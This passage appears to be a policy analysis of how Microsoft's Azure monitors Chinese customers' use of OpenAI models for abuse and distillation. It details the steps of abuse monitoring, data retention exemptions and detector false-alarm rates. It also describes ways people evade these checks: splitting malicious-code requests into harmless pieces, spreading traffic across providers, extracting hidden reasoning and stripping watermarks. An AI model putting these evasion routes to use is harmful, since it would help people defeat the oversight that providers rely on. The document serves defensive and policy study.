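Keeping the weights outside China does help protect them from **copying**, but how much is hard to measure because they can still be stolen from data centres elsewhere. Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 through 28 regions from its first day on Azure. A region that accepts requests may pass them on to another, so the number of sites that hold the weights is unknown, but each one needs good security. Chinese hackers can attack computers in other countries, and insiders can steal from them too. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets,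 worked for Google, not for a Chinese partner.

Overseas hosting gives more protection against **local staff**. A data centre's operator has to repair and replace machines, so some of its employees have physical access to them. In China those employees would work for 21Vianet, and Microsoft could not hire or dismiss them. Outside China, Microsoft can decide who gets access.

Many data centre jobs can be done remotely, so the location of the servers doesn't determine who can reach them. Microsoft has engineers in China, and whether any of them could reach OpenAI's weights would depend on internal permissions that are not public. The closest published rules cover the review of customers' prompts, not access to weights. Microsoft says that employees who review flagged prompts must use secure workstations and get a manager's approval each time. It also promises that reviewers for deployments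 in the European Economic Area are based there, but makes no similar promise for Singapore.

**Legal compulsion** may be the best argument for keeping the models out of China. 21Vianet is a Chinese company with its machines in China, so it would be poorly placed to refuse an order from the authorities. Microsoft says an organisation authorised by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, assessed Azure in China against a national cybersecurity standard. This is a routine compliance check and is not evidence that officials have taken anything from customers, but it shows that the ministry has a formal role in overseeing these data centres, which it does not have in Singapore.

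Chinese authorities could still put pressure on Microsoft through its employees and business in China. They could also order a Chinese customer to hand over its prompts and GPT's answers, but that wouldn't give them the model.

The evidence on **distillation** is more direct, because OpenAI reportedly complained to Microsoft when the models were already hosted outside China. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* also mentions an October report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra, but it does not say that they got its answers through Azure. If these reports are right, the companies did this without any data centre in China legitimately running the models.

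Azure's ordinary features would also be useful to a distiller. Stored completions saves pairs of prompts and answers so that customers can build datasets for testing or fine-tuning models, within the limits of Microsoft's terms. Global batch processes large files of requests at half the usual price, with a target of 24 hours. Both features have many legitimate uses. They work the same way for a customer in Beijing as for one in Paris, and moving the servers would not change what the customer can do with the text.

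Keeping the servers outside China doesn't protect against **harmful use** either. Microsoft's filters may block a request for help with a cyberattack, but they would do the same on Microsoft-controlled servers in Shanghai. If the answer reaches the customer, they can use it anywhere.

### Logs and the power to cut off service

Selling answers instead of weights also lets the provider keep control after the sale, a kind of control nobody has over a model whose weights are free to download. Microsoft can keep records of use, change the filters, withdraw an old model or stop serving a customer. It says it may slow or suspend a customer's access when it detects abuse. If it keeps prompts and answers for human review, it stores them in the geography of the customer's resource, so those from a resource in Singapore stay outside mainland China.

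The threat of losing access may also deter some abuse. A company that has built GPT into its products would have to replace it quickly if Microsoft suspended its account. The threat is weaker against companies like ByteDance and Tencent, which could switch to their own models. Suspension also can't recover answers a customer has already saved. With a large enough allowance on the batch service, a customer might collect a training set as large as R1's in days, before a reviewer noticed anything unusual.

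A provider that runs a model itself can log requests and close accounts in any country. But Microsoft doesn't run the data centres in China. If 21Vianet hosted GPT there, it would operate the machines and hold the contracts with customers, so Microsoft would probably need its cooperation to inspect records or suspend an account. A contract could require that cooperation, but Chinese authorities might forbid it. Hosting the models abroad is therefore the simplest way for Microsoft to keep these powers while selling to Chinese companies.

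These powers belong to Microsoft, not OpenAI. Azure runs the models without connecting to OpenAI's services, and Microsoft says that OpenAI does not have access to customers' prompts and answers. This protects the privacy of customers, including Chinese companies that may not want an American AI developer to read their requests. It also prevents OpenAI from checking Azure's traffic for signs of distillation, so OpenAI has to rely on Microsoft to look for them.

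## What does automated usage monitoring record, and what follows a flag?

Azure's abuse monitoring looks for customers who repeatedly produce harmful content or try to bypass a model's safeguards. The signals Microsoft has published could catch someone who keeps asking for malicious code, but they would probably miss a company that collects harmless answers to train a rival model. Microsoft can review past prompts only if it has stored them, and some customers can get an exemption from having their prompts stored.

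In its current documentation, Microsoft calls OpenAI's models on Azure, and some others, "Azure Direct Models". Its contracts use a newer name, "Foundry Models sold by Azure".

### From a prompt to a suspension

Azure's filters judge each request as the model answers it, whereas abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Microsoft describes a process with five steps:

1. **Classification.** AI models called classifiers check prompts and answers for types of harm, such as hate speech, and rate how severe each case is.
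2. **Pattern capture.** Algorithms score the customer's use for signs of abuse. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content. It also rises with signs of intent, such as repeated "jailbreak" attempts, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules.
3. **Automated review.** By default, another AI model checks a sample of the flagged prompts and answers to confirm the result.
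4. **Human review.** If the automated reviewer is unavailable or not confident enough, a Microsoft employee may look at the flagged material and confirm or correct the finding.
5. **Notice and action.** Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

Microsoft does not publish the score that triggers a review or say how long a customer has to respond.

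The system analyses each Azure resource as a whole, according to a Microsoft blog post. One resource might serve a single researcher or an app with a million users. Microsoft offers app operators a separate tool that ranks their users by how abusive their requests appear, but it works only if the operator attaches a user ID to each request. A company can also spread its work over several resources. Microsoft can suspend a whole subscription, which may contain many resources, but it does not say whether it adds up the signals from each.

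### What Microsoft stores and who may read it

Until 2024, Microsoft said it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It later removed that sentence from its documentation, as Simon (2025) pointed out on the company's support forum in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. A Microsoft employee replied in February 2025 that the 30-day limit still applied. In the current contract terms, Microsoft commits only to storing prompts and answers "temporarily".

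| Data | Does Microsoft store it for abuse monitoring? | For how long? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in automated review | No | Not applicable | The reviewing AI model |
| Prompts and answers held for human review | Yes | "Temporarily"; up to 30 days, according to the employee's 2025 reply | Authorised Microsoft employees, after a flag |
| Prompts and answers from exempt customers | No | Not applicable | An AI model may check them as they pass through |
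| Files, conversation histories and stored completions | No, Azure stores them for the customer's own use | Until the customer deletes them | The customer |

It is unclear whether Microsoft still stores everything or only what its systems flag. The contract could cover all prompts and answers, but the documentation describes selecting a sample for review once signs of abuse appear. If Microsoft stores only flagged material, it has no record of the text of ordinary requests.

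Microsoft says reviewers can look up a customer's request only by its ID, and only if the system has flagged the request's text or a pattern of use that includes it.

Preview versions of AI services can have different rules, and Microsoft reserves the right to store what customers send and receive through them to monitor for abuse. Azure meters all use for billing, so Microsoft should know how much a customer uses the models even when it has none of the text.

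### Modified abuse monitoring

Customers who work with highly confidential data, or who have no right to let Microsoft's employees read their data, can apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stores none of their prompts or answers for abuse review, and its employees do not examine them. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, this is the only way to get "zero data retention" on Azure.

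Microsoft accepts applications for the exemption only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and that meet further requirements. ByteDance probably qualifies as a managed customer, since Ford and Hawkins reported that Microsoft teams based in Asia manage its account. Whether ByteDance or any other Chinese buyer has the exemption is not public.

Exempt customers still face some monitoring. Automated systems may check each prompt and answer as it passes through. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review. But Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

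The exemption also prevents Microsoft from reviewing past prompts. Suppose Microsoft learns in November that a customer may have been distilling GPT since June. If it had stored the customer's prompts, an investigator could check whether they looked like a training set, although a 30-day limit would leave only the most recent month. With an exempt customer, Microsoft couldn't run even an improved detector on past requests, and would have to rely on billing totals and whatever the customer agreed to hand over.

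Microsoft appears to have tightened the exemption for some models. By April 2026 it was warning in its documentation that some advanced models "may have more stringent criteria for turning off abuse monitoring". The version online in July 2025 did not include this warning. Microsoft does not name the models or specify the criteria, so it is unclear whether the stricter criteria apply to the frontier models that Chinese companies buy.

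The exemption is a "Limited Access" service, and its terms require customers to register and keep to the uses they declared. If Microsoft asks customers to confirm that their information is still correct, they have ten business days to respond. Microsoft can suspend customers without advance notice if they break these rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same conflict between privacy and monitoring in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. To address this, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without anyone at OpenAI reading them. The rollout was due to begin in September, but the technical details were not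 yet public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic instead required customers to let it keep logs, which it argued were essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic soon said it would relax the rule for eligible businesses. OpenAI's new zero-retention system would not automatically protect its models on Azure, because Microsoft runs them separately from OpenAI's own services.

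### Does the monitoring look for distillation?

The signals Microsoft has published all concern harmful content and the intent behind it, which is hard to reconcile with Ford and Hawkins's report that monitoring helps to prevent competing products. The monitoring enforces a code of conduct that bans malware campaigns, unlawful surveillance and many other harmful uses, but does not mention training rival models. Microsoft's public pages on abuse monitoring and data handling don't describe any signal for distillation either.

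Microsoft may have such a signal and keep it secret, since publishing it would help people avoid detection. It presents its list of signals as examples and says the monitoring also covers breaches of its other product terms, which restrict training rival models. Or Bloomberg's description may have been too generous. Even if Microsoft has a secret signal, OpenAI's reported complaints suggest that the problem has not been solved.

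### What the contract forbids

Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general licence terms for its online products, contains the main restriction. Customers may not generate output, or direct or enable anyone else to generate it, "for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data" for AI models with "substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service". The terms also forbid customers to replicate a product's functionality or to extract data by scraping and similar methods.

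The meaning of "express purpose" is open to dispute. A company might collect answers while running a customer service chatbot and only later decide to train on them, so it could argue that it had generated them for another purpose. Microsoft also says it does not own the output, so the customer is free to keep it.

"Substantially similar functionality" is open to interpretation too. A general chatbot such as ByteDance's Doubao would probably fall under the ban, but a small model that only sorts complaints about food deliveries might not. It is also unclear whether the ban covers using GPT to grade a rival model's answers during training.

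Microsoft also permits some distillation. Customers may use synthetic data to fine-tune OpenAI's models and certain others through Azure, mostly on condition that they also run the resulting model there. They may fine-tune models that adapt the input or output of an application built on Microsoft's AI. These exceptions make monitoring harder, because the same million answers could be permitted or forbidden training data, depending on which model the customer trains.

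Microsoft has a stricter rule for Foundry Tools, a group of services that includes text-to-speech and translation. It forbids customers to use a service's data to "create, train, or improve" a similar or competing product, even indirectly. This rule is closer to Bloomberg's phrase about competing products, but it does not apply to OpenAI's models. All of these are standard terms, and large buyers such as ByteDance may have negotiated different ones. Their contracts are not public.

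### What heightened monitoring in China could involve

People familiar with the process told Ford and Hawkins that customers in China face no extra monitoring. Microsoft's documentation also sets out no special monitoring rules for China, but Microsoft could apply extra checks without announcing them.

If Microsoft wanted to monitor some customers more closely, it could:

- **Store their prompts and answers.** Microsoft could refuse or withdraw the exemption for particular customers. OpenAI reserves a similar right on its own API. After giving written notice, it can store and review content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.
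- **Combine a company's accounts.** It could analyse all the resources and subscriptions of a company and its subsidiaries together, so that splitting up the work would not hide a pattern.
- **Review samples without a flag.** Employees or an AI model could check random requests for signs that the customer is building a training set.
- **Compare use with a declared purpose.** It could make customers register what they plan to do and investigate if their traffic looks different. The Limited Access terms already allow Microsoft to require registration for any OpenAI model it chooses.

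Storing the text would probably help most, because it would let Microsoft investigate suspicions that arise later. It would also be the hardest measure for customers to accept, since even an honest Chinese company might object to an American supplier's employees reading its software plans.

Microsoft would also have to apply the checks based on who owns the customer, instead of the customer's billing address. If it checked only accounts registered in China, a company could avoid the checks by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

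### A customer who keeps asking for malicious code

Suppose someone at a software company in Beijing asks GPT several times a day for a program that steals saved passwords. The classifiers can record the harmful content whether the model refuses or the filters block the request. If the person then claims the program is for a novel, or tells the model to ignore its rules, the system may treat this as a jailbreak attempt. Repeated attempts raise the score further because they suggest intent.

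Once the score is high enough, an AI model reviews a sample of the requests. Microsoft bans content that supports unlawful attacks, but security firms also write attack programs to test their clients' defences, so the decision depends partly on who is asking and why. The model may not be able to reach a confident decision, and a Microsoft employee may then have to make the final judgement.

If the employee confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the company. The company might reply that it has permission to test a client's network, or it might find that one user of its app sent all the requests and block that person. If the company does nothing and the requests continue, Microsoft may suspend the company's access.

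If the company has the exemption, the classifiers and the automated reviewer can still detect the requests, but no Microsoft employee can read them to work out whether the company is a security firm or a criminal group. Microsoft could ask the company to accept human review from then on.

This process is much better at stopping persistent abuse than at preventing a single success. The system is designed to find recurring behaviour, so the person might get a working program before Microsoft sends any email. They could also ask for the program in harmless-looking pieces, such as code that reads a browser's files and code that uploads a file. Each request might pass the classifiers, and only someone who saw the requests together would recognise the plan.

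### A customer who collects a million harmless answers

Suppose another company sends GPT a million questions about mathematics, science and programming, and saves the answers to train its own chatbot. The cost would be trivial for a company of ByteDance's size.

The published signals give Microsoft no reason to flag this customer. The questions and answers contain nothing harmful, and the company does not need jailbreaks. Its abuse score stays low, so nobody reviews the requests or sends an email. Microsoft may slow down a customer that exceeds its usage limits, but it does so to protect capacity, whatever the customer's purpose. A company with a large allowance might never reach those limits. The company then does the training on its own computers, where Microsoft cannot monitor it.

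The company has probably broken its contract, but the answers alone do not prove it. Evidence might come later, from a former employee or from a new chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT. Microsoft may have deleted the text by then, or never stored it. Even if it has the text, its reviewers are allowed to read only what the system has flagged, and Microsoft does not say whether a tip from outside would allow them to read the rest.

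Microsoft could still act without the text. Its terms allow it to limit a customer's access if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking its acceptable-use rules, which include the ban on replicating a product's functionality. To act before the company had finished collecting its answers, Microsoft would need a signal that distinguished the company's requests from the million harmless questions a tutoring app might send.

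## Can monitoring tell distillation from ordinary heavy use?

Monitoring can sometimes tell distillation from ordinary heavy use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both caught distillation campaigns, mainly ones that ran through large numbers of suspicious accounts. None of the campaigns they described in 2026 appears to have involved a company that bought access in its own name, as ByteDance does from Microsoft. Such a customer would be harder to catch because it would show fewer of the signs that exposed the others.

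### What a single request reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a suspicious prompt, which tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". A bank or a supermarket chain could easily send the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all drew on the same narrow ability. Anthropic lists three typical signs of distillation: huge volume in a few subjects, very repetitive prompts, and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training a model.

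Honest customers can show all three signs. A tutoring company may want a million worked solutions to maths problems, and an insurer may send the same template all day with a different claim each time. A company testing its own customer service bot may ask GPT to grade thousands of replies, which looks much like grading a rival model's answers during training.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the available evidence into four kinds of signal. The report is about covert campaigns, but the last column of the table applies the same categories to a company that buys openly.

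| Signal | What a provider can check | Covert campaign | Large company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether requests seek reasoning, grading or synthetic data in bulk | Visible, but scattered over many accounts | Visible, but mixed with other work |
| Identity | Names, payment details, age of the account | False details or bought credentials | Genuine |
| Network | Where requests come from | Rented servers and mismatched locations | The company's usual servers |
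| Behaviour | Volume and timing | The same templates on many accounts at once | High volume, as the provider expects |

Identity and network signals do little to expose the open buyer, and its volume is unremarkable. That leaves the prompts.

CNAS says cloud providers such as Microsoft have "near-total visibility" into all four signals for the models they run. This probably overstates what Microsoft can see on Azure, where it stores no text from exempt customers and its employees can read other customers' text only after a flag. Microsoft would find it hard to detect a pattern that emerges over months without a record of that period.

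### How a training set gets lost in a large bill

ByteDance reportedly spends more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, or about $2.7 million a day. On the assumptions used earlier, a training set as large as R1's would cost at most about $1.3 million, or about half a day of that spending.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the $1 billion also covers other cloud services. Even if only a tenth of it, $100 million, went on OpenAI's models, the training set would account for just 1.3% of a year's use. A successful new feature in one app could easily add more than that. A set costing $8 million would be more noticeable, at 8%, though a company could collect it over several months.

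Large companies can also easily get natural-looking prompts. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had routed live conversations from their own customers through Claude and trained on its responses, according to the radio station WDEZ. If so, many of the prompts came from ordinary people asking for everyday help. A classifier that looks for repetitive templates would find none in such traffic, which is distillation only because the company later trains a model on the answers. Any company with a popular chatbot could do this with a model it can access.

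A distiller can also divide its requests among providers. CNAS gives the example of a campaign that reaches the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Azure and Amazon's cloud, so that each company sees only some of the requests. Microsoft might then see a modest rise in use that would look harmless even to a careful reviewer.

### How often would a flag be right?

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 20 of a provider's 10,000 customers distil its models. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

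The detector flags 18 of the 20 distillers and about 100 of the 9,980 honest customers, so only about 15% of its roughly 118 flags are correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = cb / (cb + w(1 − b))

Here b is the share of customers who distil (0.002 in the example), c is the share of distillers the detector catches (0.9), and w is the share of honest customers it wrongly flags (0.01). The table shows the results for other detectors.

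| Distillers caught | Honest customers wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | about 20 | about 100 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

Reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags far more reliable, but catching nearly every distiller barely helps. If a detector wrongly flags only one honest customer in a thousand, its flags are much more reliable than the original detector's, even if it misses half the distillers.

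If a provider ran a second, equally accurate check on the 118 flagged customers, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 16 distillers and one honest customer would remain. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. If a classifier flags a tutoring company's traffic as distillation, a human reviewer may well do the same. The second check helps most if it uses a new kind of information, such as whether the customer trains its own models and what it says it does with the answers.

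Another option is to watch only the biggest customers. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 use the model enough to collect a useful training set, and all 20 distillers are among them. The original detector would then wrongly flag only about five customers, and 79% of its flags would be right. But big honest customers resemble distillers more than small ones do. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, there would be 48 false flags, and only 27% of all flags would be right.

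All these numbers are invented, because no provider has published its detector's error rates or knows how many of its customers distil. The false-alarm problem is less serious for Microsoft's largest customers in China, because Bloomberg named only four significant buyers and Microsoft could investigate them all without a detector to pick them out. All four train their own models, so they have a possible use for GPT's answers, but Microsoft would lack proof of what they did with those answers.

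### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all went public with accusations of distillation in February 2026.

| Source | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Stated basis for naming the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Part of a total of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Hundreds, within the same total | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
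| Anthropic | MiniMax | Part of the same total | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |
| Google | Nobody by name | None reported | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Not applicable |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek, among others | None reported | None reported | Its observations of DeepSeek employees |

Anthropic, which gives the most detail, says it identified each company with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and in some cases with help from industry partners that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

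Most of these clues come from running many accounts under false pretences. A company with one legitimate Azure contract has no reason to synchronise fake accounts or share a credit card among them. The campaigns therefore show that providers can find covert networks, but they offer little evidence of whether Microsoft could catch a known customer distilling a model.

A provider also has to look across accounts, because distillation can look ordinary within a single account. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

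Google and OpenAI disclosed less. The campaign Google described aimed to extract its model's reasoning, according to CNAS. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says that Google called this intellectual property theft and attributed it to companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

OpenAI made its accusations in a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP. OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" and said it had seen several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories behave in ways consistent with distillation, according to Mahmood. It also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reported.

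Nathan Lambert, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the distillers' 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even divided among the three companies, this far exceeds the fine-tuning set for R1. That is plausible for MiniMax and Moonshot, but if exchanges were of similar length in all three campaigns, DeepSeek collected only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than both the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for R1's set and the 4.3 billion implied by the average length of R1's examples. DeepSeek's campaign may still have been valuable, since it used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and even a short grade can be useful.

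Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The case is the best published evidence that a provider can detect distillation early enough to interfere with it, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place by the time it detected the campaign.

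Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. It has good reasons to keep its methods secret, but the secrecy makes it impossible to judge how strong the identifications are. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

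China's government called claims of illicit distillation "groundless", according to Fortune (2026). When the White House accused mainly Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

### Larger campaigns and fewer prompts per user

The campaigns disclosed since February vary greatly in size. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. WDEZ reported that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent. At the peak, that is an average of over 800 exchanges per account per day, far more than most individual users would need.

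If those exchanges were as long as the earlier ones, they contained roughly 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, which would cost $57 million to $151 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. This estimate is rough because some of the tokens were probably input, which is cheaper. But even ByteDance could not easily hide a campaign of this size in its Azure bill, so Microsoft might notice the very largest campaigns from volume alone.

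At the other extreme, OpenAI found a campaign in which thousands of users sent only a few prompts each. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, which grew until 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. No limit on individual use would have caught users who averaged four prompts each, and OpenAI could find them only because their prompts had something unusual in common. By 28 July it had counted 15,000 suspicious users and said it had fully disrupted the operation, almost four weeks after the first signs.

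OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, though it was unsure whether all of it was related. It published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk. None of the four significant Azure buyers that Bloomberg named is on the list, but this is only weak evidence that they aren't distilling. CyberScoop reported that the advisory was about companies that spread requests across many accounts and platforms, which a company buying openly wouldn't need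 to do.

### The October report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese developers that wanted to extract the model's abilities as a growing group of customers. People with direct knowledge told the publication that DeepSeek and Moonshot had "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identified these as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days later.

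OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by the following day, according to the Thai news site RYT9. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had detected the activity itself.

After the July campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and expanded its network monitoring. If the report is right, two companies still got enough output from its next model to help train their own.

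The developers turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had some effect, since the developers would otherwise have had less reason to move, but also that one company's defences can shift the problem to another. If OpenAI now made its models harder to distil through its own service, Azure might become more attractive to distillers.

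### What the disclosures leave out

Nobody can work out a detector's success rate from the campaigns it caught alone. If a provider has found five campaigns, it may have missed one or fifty. CNAS thinks the true volume of distillation is probably far larger than the published figures, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed from the disclosures.

The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February and 151 million from a single company in September. Distillation may have grown, Anthropic may have got better at finding it, or both.

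A provider could learn more by asking a team to collect a training set without telling the people who run the detector, then seeing whether they notice. After enough trials, it would know how often it catches the methods that the team used. CNAS recommends that American companies jointly commission such tests of their platforms. For Azure, the most useful test would include a mock customer with a genuine contract and plenty of legitimate traffic, as well as the usual network of fake accounts.

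### How experts judge the monitoring

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April that methods to detect and limit industrial-scale distillation were becoming more sophisticated, and argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The reports about Astra six months later make his optimism look premature, though they rely on unnamed sources.

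Mahmood was more cautious in his testimony that month. He called American companies' efforts "nascent" and, drawing on OpenAI's memo, said enforcement is difficult because distillers keep changing their methods and companies want to keep allowing some distillation. The second reason applies to Azure, where customers may use synthetic data to fine-tune some models. Serving those customers well increases the amount of legitimate traffic that looks like distillation.

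CNAS says existing defences have found major campaigns but aren't enough on their own. It says intermediaries can weaken each of the four signals, and that no single company or agency has enough information, authority and incentive to deal with the problem. Cloud providers, for instance, see the traffic but don't depend on any one model staying ahead. Several also sell models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Microsoft has mixed incentives because it earns money from Chinese customers but also owns a large share of OpenAI.

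CNAS proposes that companies compare suspicious prompts without sharing the text. Each company would turn the prompts into hashes, short codes computed from the text, and compare them in a common database. Matches at several companies would suggest a single campaign. This could help Microsoft and OpenAI in particular, because OpenAI can't examine Azure's traffic. But it would work only for prompts similar enough to match, so it would be little use against a company that trains on varied conversations with real customers.

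Legal uncertainty may also make American companies hesitate to share such signals. CNAS points to competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so the uncertainty has slowed cooperation but not prevented it.

### Hiding the reasoning

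Because detection is unreliable, developers also try to make the answers less useful for training. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) lists three approaches: altering outputs slightly, planting bad training data and limiting the information in each answer. It gives no results for any of them.

The most common way to limit the information available to distillers is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary, as OpenAI does with most of its models. This withholds the intermediate steps, which are especially useful for training a student model to solve hard problems.

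The July campaign against OpenAI exposed a weakness in this approach. The operators got the model to reproduce protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI has since fixed the bug and said other developers' models had the same weakness, according to Johnson. Anthropic says DeepSeek had tried a simpler method with Claude, asking it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a completed answer. That reasoning can be useful as training material even if it doesn't match how Claude reached the answer.

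Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. A programmer who gets a wrong answer can't see which step went wrong, and a company that must justify its decisions has less to show an auditor. The benefit of hiding it is also limited, because Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found that student models still learned from summaries alone.

### Marking the text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. It may help to prove later that someone trained a model on that text, but it doesn't stop them from doing so.

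Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a widely studied design. Before the model writes each token, a secret rule divides all possible tokens into a green list and a red list. The model then gets a slight push towards green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and calculate how surprising the total is:

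z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is one half and 560 of 1,000 tokens are green, z is 3.8. The probability of getting a value that high by chance is less than one in 10,000.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that the pattern can carry over to a student model. With access to the student's weights, the researchers could detect the training with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text had a watermark. Such access is often realistic because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

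An investigator can detect even a faint trace in the student by generating enough text. If 51% of the student's tokens were green, 1,000 tokens would be too few to detect it, but 100,000 would give a z-score of 6.3. This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so the investigator would have to remove repeated passages first.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a distiller could thoroughly remove the inherited watermark by using some ways of rewording the training text or of counteracting the pattern in the finished student. The second approach also preserved what the student had learned. Watermarks are therefore less likely to expose a company that takes care to remove them.

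Watermarking appears to make little difference to honest users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports that when Google tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini model, users rated the watermarked text about as highly as the rest. Watermarking works less well on text that allows little choice of words, such as code and mathematics, which are among the outputs distillers most want. In such text, a watermark strong enough to detect easily would cause errors.

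A watermark could be particularly useful on Azure, where the main difficulty is proving what a customer did with answers it bought legitimately. If Microsoft used a different secret watermarking rule for each large customer, traces of a watermark in a rival model could point to the account that supplied the text. But the customer might have passed the text on, or one of its users might have copied it, so Microsoft would still need to investigate.

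### Making answers teach less

Some researchers go further and change a model's answers so that a student learns less from them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Antidistillation Sampling* by adjusting the odds of each token the teacher might write next:

probability of token i ∝ exp(log pᵢ / τ + λdᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher would normally give the token, and τ is the temperature. The new term dᵢ is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student. To calculate it, the researchers used two slightly different copies of a small stand-in model, one of which they had altered to be worse at the task. Tokens that the worse copy favours get a higher dᵢ, and λ controls how strongly dᵢ affects the teacher's choice.

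For example, suppose the teacher would choose one word 60% of the time and another 40%. If d is −1 for the first and 1 for the second, a λ of 0.2 makes them almost equally likely at a temperature of 1. The teacher still writes sensible text, but over thousands of tokens it chooses more of the words that are bad for students.

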